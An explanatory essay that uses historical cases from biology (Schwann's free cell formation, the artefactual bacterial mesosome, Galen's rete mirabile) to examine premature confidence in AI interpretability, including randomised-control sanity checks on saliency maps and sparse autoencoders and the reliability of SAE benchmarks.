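# Premature confidence in AI interpretability: lessons from early anatomy, genetics and neuroscience

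## Early instruments in biology and the tools used on AI models

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts and activity. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. An automatic training procedure sets those strengths, so even the people who build a network do not know in detail how it arrives at its answers. Many interpretability researchers compare their work to early biology, when anatomists and physiologists first examined living things with instruments that showed only a small part of what was there.

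Some early biologists became certain of mechanisms that do not exist, while others with equally crude tools made claims that still stand. The difference matters because interpretability researchers want to use their findings to judge whether AI models are fit for use, where a confident mistake would do more harm than admitting what they don't know.

### What early biologists could see

*A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* (Somssich, 2022) describes the first compound microscopes as hollow tubes with a lens at each end, which magnified up to 25 times. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper who wanted to examine thread more closely, made tiny lenses that magnified up to 250 times. In 1665 the English polymath Robert Hooke examined a slice of cork, saw cavities like those of a honeycomb and named them cells.

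Hooke saw the thick outer walls of plant cells, but microscopes of the time could not show the membrane that encloses every living cell, plant or animal. Lombard (2014), in *Once upon a time the cell membranes*, recounts how microscopists debated the walls for over 150 years without being able to tell wall from membrane. They could not distinguish an invisible membrane from an absent one, and many later nineteenth-century biologists decided that cells could exist without membranes. Max Schultze, who studied single-celled organisms, thought membranes were a hardening of the cell's surface and a sign of degeneration.

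Other methods also had limits. Dissection showed the organs of a dead body but could not show them working. Staining colours some structures in a slice of tissue and leaves others pale. It gave still pictures of dead cells, and the preparation could create structures that the living tissue never had. Scientists call an apparent finding an artefact when it comes from the method rather than the thing under study. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, whose work supported the neuron doctrine (the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells), added small arrows to his drawings to mark the direction of nerve signals. According to *The Brain as Circuit*, Cajal deduced the direction, and with it established the idea of the brain as a circuit.

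Physicians studied people with injuries to learn what a part of the body did, and physiologists damaged the part in animals and noted which ability disappeared. This method identifies what the body cannot do without the part, which is not quite the same as what the part does. Compensation, in which other parts take over, can hide the loss altogether. Breeders crossed plants or animals and counted traits in the offspring, but they could not see the hereditary factors themselves. In the twentieth century, physiologists learned to record the electrical pulses of one nerve cell while an animal looked at shapes. They could measure the cell's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responded to one kind of input than to others, but only among the shapes they had thought to show. They also had no record of most of the neighbouring cells.

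### Schwann's cell theory

In the 1830s Matthias Schleiden, a botanist in Berlin, tried to find out where new plant cells come from. According to Somssich, Schleiden examined the endosperm of palm seeds, the tissue that feeds the embryo, and saw nuclei with no cells around them. He concluded that every new cell starts from a small granule, the nucleolus. He thought the nucleus grows around this granule, the cell swells out of the nucleus like a bubble, and the wall forms last. Over dinner in 1837 he described the importance of the nucleus to his colleague Theodor Schwann, who had recently seen nuclei in the notochord of toads (the flexible rod along an embryo's back). Schwann then found nuclei in mammalian cartilage too, and in 1839 he published a single theory for plants and animals.

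According to Lombard's summary, the process began with a shapeless substance called the cytoblastema. Part of it coagulated into a nucleolus, which took up material much as a crystal grows in solution, and membranes hardened at the boundaries of the nucleus and the cell. Schleiden thought this happened only inside existing cells, while Schwann thought it could also happen outside them.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay about the insides of an AI vision model, quote a summary of Schwann's theory that appears in many biology texts and whose source they could not trace. It has three claims:

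- The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things.
- The cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms.
- Cells form freely, in the way that crystals do.

Biologists still accept that cells are the units and building blocks of life. However, cells form when existing cells divide, not by crystallising out of fluid.

Schwann tried to keep observation separate from speculation. In the 1847 English translation of his book, *Microscopical Researches*, he wrote that he had aimed to show "from observation alone" how the parts of organisms form. He placed his more speculative ideas at the end under a separate name and, according to *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends*, did not count them as part of his cell theory. But he treated the sequence from fluid to nucleus to cell as something he had observed, when he had inferred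 it from seeing free nuclei. The inference was also a familiar one. *The Schema and Organization of the Cell* traces the idea of tissues coagulating from a structureless fluid to the circle of Johannes Müller, where Schwann was Müller's assistant.

Readers accepted Schwann's whole theory. An 1840 review, *Microscopical Researches Respecting the Identity of Structure and Mode of Growth*, called it "the accurate expression of an important law of nature". Contrary evidence came from the botanist Hugo von Mohl, who had documented dividing cells in an alga in 1835, and from Carl Nägeli, who saw division in pollen in 1842. By 1846 the *Report on the Progress of Human Anatomy and Physiology* conceded that much of the newer evidence did not fit Schwann's system, but found nothing to put in its place except "a crowd of unconnected facts".

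The embryologist Robert Remak observed red blood cells of chick embryos at various stages of division and found that a frog's egg also divides just after fertilisation. He rejected free cell formation outright in 1852, according to *Virchow's Pathological Views*. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow then popularised the principle with the phrase *omnis cellula e cellula*, every cell from a cell. Biologists did not agree at once, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Theory of Cells as Basic Units of Life* (2023). An American textbook still taught free cell formation in 1857, and *A Glance at the Rise and Progress of Cell Theories* attributes the delay to the great authority of Schleiden and Schwann. As late as 1867, Montgomery put Schwann's sentence about crystallisation on the title page of *On the Formation of So-Called Cells in Animal Bodies*. The true parts of the theory made free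 cell formation more credible, and Somssich writes that the theory's appeal held back research on cell division for decades.

### When confidence is premature

Confidence in a claim is premature when the claim is stronger than the tool behind it could have told apart from its rivals. Whether the claim later proves true does not enter into it, since a lucky guess was still a guess when its author made it. Four questions bring out the gap in a particular case:

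1. What did the researchers see?
2. What did they claim?
3. What else would have looked the same?
4. Which test separated the possibilities?

Schleiden saw free nuclei in palm endosperm, and he and Schwann claimed that all cells form around a nucleus that has condensed out of fluid. But in this unusual tissue, Somssich explains, nuclei divide before any walls form, so four to eight of them float free until walls separate them into cells. A nucleus produced by division would have looked the same as one that had just condensed. To tell the two apart, biologists needed tissues in which they could see whole cells dividing. Even that did not settle the question immediately, because cells might divide in algae and condense in cartilage. The frog's egg was stronger evidence because the whole animal develops from it.

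Researchers can sometimes use a randomised control to tell a real finding from an artefact. They replace the relevant structure, in the system or the tool, with random values and repeat the analysis. If the finding appears just as clearly, it is probably an artefact.

### How researchers look inside a network

An artificial neuron is one unit inside a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −1, such a unit outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. With inputs 1 and 4 and the same weights, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0. Researchers call this output the unit's activation. They also use the word for the list of outputs from a whole layer, which is a group of units that run in parallel.

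A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, but must represent dogs, boats and cars. It might represent dogs with the direction (1, 0), which uses only A, boats with (0, 1), which uses only B, and cars with (0.6, 0.8), which uses both. A car feature of strength 5 produces an activation of 3 in A and 4 in B. To read off the car feature, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

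Neuron A now responds to both dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to inputs that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* describes a well-known real example, a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible links between meanings.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, as the toy layer does with three features in two neurons. A photograph with a dog of strength 3 and a boat of strength 4 gives activations of 3 and 4, the same as a car, so the layer cannot distinguish the two. Olah and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together. A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions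 but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so large layers also have far more room for features. In the vision model InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector whose signal, one layer later, spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. How far superposition explains polysemantic neurons is in dispute, and Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence.

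The simplest technique is to record a unit's activations on many inputs and collect the inputs that excite it most. In feature visualisation, the researcher gradually adjusts an image to increase the unit's activation, then looks at what has appeared in the image. This gives causal evidence about one thing that excites the unit, but not a full list of such things.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. In the toy layer, it might learn the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and report a car whenever the weighted sum exceeds 4. It would then also report a car for the dog with the boat. A probe's success also does not show that the network uses the property.

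A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Given activations of 3 and 4, and a dictionary of dog, boat and car, it would tend to give "car, 5" rather than "dog, 3, and boat, 4", because that uses one item instead of two. This is reasonable if cars are more common than dogs beside boats, but the preference for fewer items comes from the tool. Researchers can also turn a dictionary item up and watch the effect. MIT Technology Review (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found a part of its model Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers boosted it, the model brought the bridge into almost every response.

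Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. Setting neuron A to zero on the car photograph lowers the car reading from 5 to 3.2. In activation patching, the researcher records an activation on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. If inserting the pair (3, 4) from the car photograph during a run on a dog photograph changes the answer to "car", the activation has a causal effect on the output. Researchers have used patching to locate where language models store facts. However, *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing a different part from the one where strong evidence had placed it.

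Researchers assemble such pieces into circuits. A circuit is a small set of connected components that, they claim, carries out one behaviour. InceptionV1's car detector, for instance, combines signals for windows at the top of its field with signals for wheels at the bottom. The faithfulness of a circuit, or of any other proposed explanation, is how well it reproduces what the full model does.

### Where the comparison comes from

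Interpretability researchers drew the parallel with biology themselves. Olah and colleagues open their essay with moments when a new instrument let scientists "zoom in", the microscope first among them, and ask whether the study of neural networks has reached a similar point. They then set out three claims of their own, in deliberate imitation of Schwann's:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
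- Weights connect features into circuits.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

They add that researchers can rigorously study both features and circuits. They call all three claims speculative, and they cite Schwann's account of cell formation, which they say "turned out to be horribly wrong", as a precedent for stating a strong claim that might be false. Speculation labeled as such is not premature confidence, and they are open about how uneven their evidence is. They offer seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, including artificial test images, rotated photographs and a version of the detector that they rebuilt by setting the weights by hand. They concede that even these do not rule out some rare second cause of firing. They call their evidence that features recur across models "anecdotal".

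Five years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic put the comparison in the title of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The paper likens training to evolution, a simple process with intricate products, and features to cells. It warns against taking the second likeness too literally because features, unlike cells, do not yet have a clear definition. By January 2026 the idea had reached the general press, with MIT Technology Review presenting researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "the new biologists". Joshua Batson of Anthropic told the magazine, "This is very much a biological type of analysis."

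Lindsey and colleagues' first worked example shows how the four questions apply to an interpretability claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The team built a replacement model, a more readable approximation with 30 million features, and found a path in it from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They claimed that the original model takes the same two steps. A model that had memorised the sentence would also answer "Austin", so the team tested the claim by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which pure memorisation would not predict. They concluded that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut here.

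The researchers make a narrow claim. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They also warn that some of their interventions agree with the predicted path automatically because of how they are carried out, so they put most weight on changes in the model's final output. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected in MIT Technology Review that Anthropic is learning only about its substitute models rather than the systems people use. The Sacramento test partly answers this objection because the researchers ran it on the original model, but the objection applies fully to any finding based only on a substitute model.

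## Structures created by the preparation

When microscopists first looked inside bacteria in the 1950s, they also studied altered specimens rather than living cells. An electron microscope shows far finer detail than a light microscope, but the specimen must sit in a vacuum and be much thinner than a cell. Microscopists therefore killed the bacteria and hardened them with chemicals, a step called fixation, then embedded them in plastic and sliced them. For about twenty years, many of them mistook a structure created by fixation for an organelle (a working part of a cell).

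### The bacterial mesosome

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier reported what they called peripheral bodies in electron micrographs of sliced bacteria. The bodies looked like pockets, tubes and layers formed by inward folds of the cell membrane. In 1958 Antoinette Ryter and colleagues refined a method of fixing cells with osmium tetroxide, a heavy-metal compound, and the method gave reproducible images of the cell's interior. In 1960 Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome.

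Biologists soon proposed functions for the mesosome, as Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*. Woutera van Iterson, who headed the electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam where Nanninga worked, supposed that mesosomes were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in larger cells. Others thought they helped build the cell wall or divide the cell. The most detailed proposal concerned DNA. In 1963 Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin suggested that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that new membrane growing between the two copies pushes them apart. Biologists already found this theory attractive when the mesosome filled a gap in it. Ryter cut *Bacillus subtilis* into series of slices and saw mesosomes touching the nucleoid, the region that holds the DNA. In the model that followed, the mesosome anchors the DNA to the membrane and then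 splits in two, with each half taking one copy.

Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracturing. The microscopist freezes the cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the replica. The technique needs no chemical fixation, and other researchers had found that frozen yeast could keep growing after thawing, which suggested that freezing did little damage. At first the results seemed to agree with those from chemically fixed cells. *Structural Features of Mesosomes*, an early paper from this work, still described the mesosome's envelope and how it differed from the cell membrane.

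Nanninga eventually concluded that unfixed cells had no mesosomes at all. When he treated the bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, the mesosomes appeared. The comparison is strong because he used the same species and technique and changed only the fixative. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a second memoir from the Amsterdam laboratory, also reports that the unfixed cells showed no sign of mesosomes. Nanninga still met disbelief at conferences and sometimes open hostility. He ended his 1971 paper by advising "some care" in drawing conclusions from fixed material, which he now describes as a softened version of his real opinion.

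Better freezing methods settled the matter for most microbiologists. In 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts" in the title of a paper. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) examined slices of frozen bacteria that they had not fixed, stained or dried. Cutting frozen cells damages them badly, but the damage always follows the direction of the knife, so the team could recognise and allow for it. They confirmed that mesosomes are artefacts and reported that these "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation".

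How a fixative folds a membrane is less certain. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, a study of stacked membranes in other cells, proposes that fixation draws water out of the enclosed space, so the space shrinks while the membrane keeps its length, and the excess membrane crumples. The researchers reproducibly obtained convoluted membranes with chemical fixation but never with rapid freezing under high pressure.

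A structure that is missing from frozen cells is not necessarily an artefact. The nucleoid was also hard to see in Dubochet and colleagues' frozen sections of growing bacteria, and it became clearer after fixation or staining. But biologists knew from evidence other than electron microscopy that bacteria have DNA. Some microscopists also made the opposite mistake, dismissing the Golgi apparatus, a real organelle, as an artefact of staining.

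Some bacteria may have mesosomes after all. *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, January 2026) reported membrane folds in about 35% of the cells examined. The team froze whole cells without chemical fixation and reconstructed them in three dimensions, so osmium cannot be the cause. However, *D. acidovorans* belongs to a different group of bacteria from the species in which microscopists first described mesosomes, and the team only suggests possible functions, such as coping with a shortage of iron. The finding shows that some bacteria can have folded inner membranes, but it does not show that living *B. subtilis* cells contain the folds that appeared or disappeared depending on the fixative.

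### Why so many laboratories could repeat it

Microbiologists kept finding the mesosome for years because they kept using the step that created it, osmium fixation. Laboratories had reasonably adopted this step because it gave consistent images, but a procedure that produces the same artefact every time also gives consistent images. Repeating a procedure guards against accidents, such as a contaminated sample or a careless cut, but not against errors the procedure itself causes.

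Suppose a laboratory using osmium would see folds 90% of the time if living bacteria had mesosomes, and also 90% of the time if osmium created them. Seeing folds then favours neither explanation, because the ratio of the two chances is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. If ten laboratories all see folds, the combined ratio is still 1. Now suppose a laboratory freezing unfixed cells would see folds 90% of the time if mesosomes were real, but only 5% of the time if osmium created them. If it sees none, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5 to 1 in favour of the artefact, so this one result is stronger evidence than any number of osmium results that show folds.

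Artefacts can also vary with real differences between specimens, which makes them harder to dismiss. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports mesosome-like structures in many *B. subtilis* cells treated with diaphorin, a toxic compound, and in few untreated cells. It attributes this to the effect of such agents on the membrane. If so, a microscopist could find a reliable difference between sick and healthy bacteria and still be wrong to think that either has mesosomes when alive.

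### The philosophers' dispute

The episode became a test case for robustness, the principle that a result is probably real if several independent methods agree on it. The philosopher Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the principle failed in this case. Sylvia Culp's reply, *Defending Robustness* (1994), summarises his argument. Microscopists spent 15 years interpreting micrographs made by a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes before deciding that mesosomes were artefacts, so agreement between methods had supported the wrong answer. Rasmussen also held that the microscopists did not use robustness to decide the question and would not have been justified in using it.

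Culp answered that a fuller reading of the research literature reverses the result. She argued that the data showing no mesosomes were ultimately more robust, and that microscopists rightly relied on this. Robert Hudson disagreed with the terms of this defence. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he attributed "reliable process reasoning" to the microbiologists, meaning that they first gave grounds for trusting a procedure and then accepted what it showed. In 2001 Rasmussen attacked the whole practice of drawing philosophical lessons from such histories, and Hudson addressed that criticism in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003).

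The strength of the early evidence depends on how one counts methods. Thin slices of fixed cells and freeze-fractured fixed cells are two techniques, but both use osmium, so their agreement is little evidence about osmium's effects. The evidence looks robust if each technique counts separately, but because the techniques could go wrong in the same way, they are close to a single method used many times. Culp's principle survives if "independent" means "unlikely to fail in the same way", but to judge that, a microscopist needs some of the knowledge Hudson stresses, which is how each method fails. Dubochet and colleagues had it when they recognised the marks of the knife. Nanninga's comparison needed less of it, since he changed one step and watched the structure appear.

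### Randomising the network

Interpretability researchers can make a similar comparison by using a randomised network as a control. The best-known early example tested saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again.

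Plain gradient maps, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, changed when the network's higher layers were made random, as did maps from a method called Grad-CAM. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. People had not noticed the fault by looking at the maps because the outline of a bird seems a convincing explanation of the answer "bird". In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real link between image and answer to learn, and some maps again changed little. A method that passes both tests may still give wrong maps, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what they do.

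Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the activations of trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, and of transformers that still had their random starting weights. A language model then described each dictionary item, and the team measured how well the description predicted which new passages would activate the item. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar.

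The items from the random networks may still be meaningful. The inputs were real text, and a layer with random weights responds in a similar way each time the same word comes up. An SAE can therefore find an item for a particular word in a network that has learned nothing. The item's description is then accurate, but it describes a regularity in the text. So a good score can show that an item has a clear meaning without showing that the network learned the concept.

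### Randomising part of the tool

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, a team led from HSE University in Moscow, ran a different control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the language model fully trained and put the random values in the SAE, then tested whether this affected the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs.

They began with artificial activations built from known features. The true features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, in varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 dictionary items and a target of 20 active items at a time, to match how the activations were made. They measured success by explained variance and recovery. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, where 1 is perfect and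 0 is no better than always giving the average. Recovery is how closely a true feature's direction matches the nearest item in the dictionary.

In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 71%, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The frequencies the team chose explain much of this result, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active. An SAE that finds only these features can therefore reproduce much of the data while missing more than 90% of all features.

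When the team made every feature equally common, the same three kinds of SAE still recovered almost nothing, despite reaching an explained variance of about 67%, so rarity does not fully explain the failure. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match, whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations fairly well, which is a larger version of the ambiguity in the earlier toy layer, where "car, 5" and "dog, 3, and boat, 4" gave identical activations. The artificial features were simpler than real ones, because each was active independently of the others.

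Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so for the second experiment the team needed another standard. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which dictionary items are active and how strongly, and the decoder holds a direction for each item and adds the active ones together. The team trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 dictionary items each, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

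- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, while its encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder has random weights in its encoder, which largely fix the inputs that activate each item. It learns only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts from random directions and may adjust them slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, which means turning by no more than about 37 degrees.

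The third version came from an observation the team made during ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most directions were still near their random starting points.

The team then compared scores on common tests. The interpretability test resembles the one in Heap and colleagues' study. One language model describes a dictionary item, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of the passages do, so random guessing scores 0.5. In sparse probing, researchers use a probe to detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the single most useful dictionary item. Random guessing again scores 0.5. In causal editing, researchers swap some items' values between two inputs. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak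 French.

| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline with random parts | Difference | Share of the trained SAE's score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.40, about 8% |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.22, about 14% |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | None |

On these figures, learning the part that the team randomised adds very little. Seen alone, the baseline's scores would have looked like evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates sparse probing scores, because among tens of thousands of items some will match any concept by chance, much as a brain scan with enough measuring points can show "activity" in a dead salmon.

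However, the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. No single baseline matched them on every test. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.55 on causal editing. The editing score of 0.73 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each version was trained only three times. They were better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance.

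The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real feature at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This meets the required similarity of 0.8 to the start and gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, far more than chance would give in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The direction can therefore carry a good deal of learned information. The team calculates that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, but this is correct only for an exact match. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3 with such a feature, causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Because these drops are small, the criticism of the tests mostly stands, but the baseline cannot show that learned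 directions are useless.

### Testing the tests

A test might still rank better SAEs above worse ones even if random parts can score well on it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked this for six tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some of which could be active only if a parent feature was. He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with a ranking by how well they had recovered the true features.

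Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well on tasks that mixed features inside and outside the SAE's expected range. Its rank correlation with recovery was between 0.55 and 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But it was poor at separating good SAEs from each other. On the easiest tasks, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

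Two other tests failed. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the items most important to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms that category's classifier more than the others. At its usual setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together. It then deletes the items tied to the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias this removes. Chanin ran this test on a perfect SAE, built from the true features, which scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On real activations from Gemma, scores on both tests fell as training went on when the tests deleted 500 items at a time. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

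Even the sounder tests are unreliable for the small differences that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each from different random starts. On several tests, including ordinary sparse probing with one item, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. A researcher who ran such a test once would report a winner determined largely by luck. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

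Interpretability scoring and causal editing need real language, so Chanin could not compare them with known features. But he ran all six tests on two deliberately damaged SAEs. In one, he shuffled the decoder so that each item had another item's direction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random values, then adjusted the SAE so that about as many items were active as before.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Entirely random |
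|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five items | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the directions had no effect on the probing and interpretability scores, because those tests depend only on when an item is active, not on its direction. This explains part of Korznikov and colleagues' result. A Frozen Decoder has random directions but a trained encoder, and two of the three tests in their comparison depend only on the encoder. Causal editing does use the directions, and the shuffled SAE's performance collapsed on that test.

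### What a weak test leaves open

The last column of that table is the best evidence in favour of SAEs in this group of studies. An entirely random SAE did worse than the trained one on all six tests, so training does improve the scores. But on both kinds of probing, the random SAE still scored about two-thirds as far above chance as the trained one. Someone who assumed that an untrained SAE would score 0.5 might see 0.74 as a modest success.

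Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs fail. For the experiments on real models, this is the right reading. If a trained SAE and a partly random one get the same score, the score cannot show that the trained SAE found the model's features, though it may still have found them. The experiments on artificial data are stronger evidence against SAEs, because the team knew the true features and could see that most SAEs had missed them. It is unclear how far this result applies to language models, because TopK did far better than the other designs on artificial data, but its frozen versions were only about as competitive as theirs on real activations.

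Defenders can also argue that items shouldn't be judged individually, because a concept might be spread over a small group of them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with a probe that used five items. The best baselines then scored 3–8% below the trained SAEs, a modest gap. This defence also conflicts with common practice, because researchers usually label and adjust items one at a time.

SAE features are in one respect less secure than mesosomes were, because they replicate poorly. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. An unshared feature could still be real, just as two incomplete surveys of the same forest may list different trees, but researchers then need evidence about that particular feature. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment provides such evidence, since the team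 boosted one feature and the original model's answers changed to match. This shows that the feature's direction can steer the model towards the bridge, which would be true however the researchers had found it. The experiment does not show whether the model relies on that direction when it reads about the bridge in ordinary text.

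## Findings from one convenient specimen

An observation can be free of artefacts and still lead to a false claim if the researcher applies it to something else. Galen, a Greek physician who practised in Rome in the second century, correctly described a net of fine blood vessels at the base of the brain in animals. Anatomists later called it the rete mirabile, or wonderful net, and for more than a thousand years they wrongly believed that people had one too.

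### The net that people do not have

Galen dissected animals, particularly oxen and monkeys, but never a human body, according to *Cerebellum*, a history of that anatomical term. *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy* (Parent, 2019) describes Galen's theory that the net refined "vital spirit", carried there by the blood, into "animal spirit". In this theory, the cavities of the brain stored the animal spirit, which then flowed through hollow nerves to produce sensation and movement.

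Human dissection was rare until Italian anatomists revived it in the late Middle Ages, and even then they kept describing the net. Mondino de' Liuzzi, who taught at Bologna, wrote a manual in about 1316 that gave detailed instructions for dissecting it. Leonardo da Vinci, who dissected human bodies, drew it at the base of a human brain.

In 1521 Berengario da Carpi, a surgeon at Bologna, reported that he had dissected more than a hundred heads almost solely to find the rete mirabile, the net of arteries Galen had described. He had often seen something like a network near the pituitary gland but was unsure whether Galen meant this. Failing to find a delicate structure is weak evidence against it, because the dissector may have missed or destroyed it. Berengario got better evidence by testing Galen's account, in which the arteries entering the skull divide into tiny branches, form the net,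 and then join into two arteries that rise to the brain. He pushed a thin stylus down these two arteries, and it reached the base of the skull without meeting the obstruction a net would have caused. He decided that Galen "imagined the rete mirabile but never saw it". He was right that people don't have the net but unfair to Galen, since sheep and oxen do.

Anatomists kept drawing the rete mirabile, a network of blood vessels at the base of the brain in some animals. Andreas Vesalius included it in his anatomical tables of 1538, labelled as the place where vital spirit becomes animal spirit. Five years later, in *De humani corporis fabrica*, he denied that people have it and admitted that he had used animals such as sheep or oxen to show it in public lectures. *The role of Vesalius and his contemporaries* credits him with the disproof, although Berengario had published the stylus test 22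 years before the *Fabrica*.

Parent attributes the continued belief in the net to Galen's authority. The net's supposed role in making animal spirit probably helped too, because an anatomist who rejected the net had to explain where else the body made the spirit. Berengario moved its production to the small arteries of the pia mater, the inner membrane around the brain, which let him reject the net while keeping the rest of Galen's physiology.

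Dissecting more oxen would never have exposed the mistake, because oxen have the net whether or not people do.

### When a finding transfers

A model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that biologists study closely because it is convenient, in the hope of learning about other species. The hope is reasonable because related species inherit much of their biology from common ancestors. Most of an ox's organs have human counterparts, so Galen was often right when he inferred human anatomy from animals, which made his errors harder to notice.

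Researchers are justified in applying a finding from one species to another when they have a reason to expect that the two share a mechanism and have checked the finding in the second species. The check can be much smaller than the original study, as Berengario's was. The claim's level of detail also matters. Arteries carry blood to the brain in both oxen and people, but they form a net on the way only in oxen.

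Interpretability researchers have favourite specimens too. One is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, which may be as unrepresentative of language models as InceptionV1 is of vision models. Another is the toy model, a tiny network trained on an artificial task. Researchers also tend to use prompts built from a few fixed templates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives typical reasons for choosing GPT-2 small and one popular task: success is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with earlier findings.

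Networks with similar designs, trained on similar text, may well develop similar mechanisms. However, each network usually starts from its own random weights rather than from a common ancestor, so researchers have to test for shared mechanisms directly.

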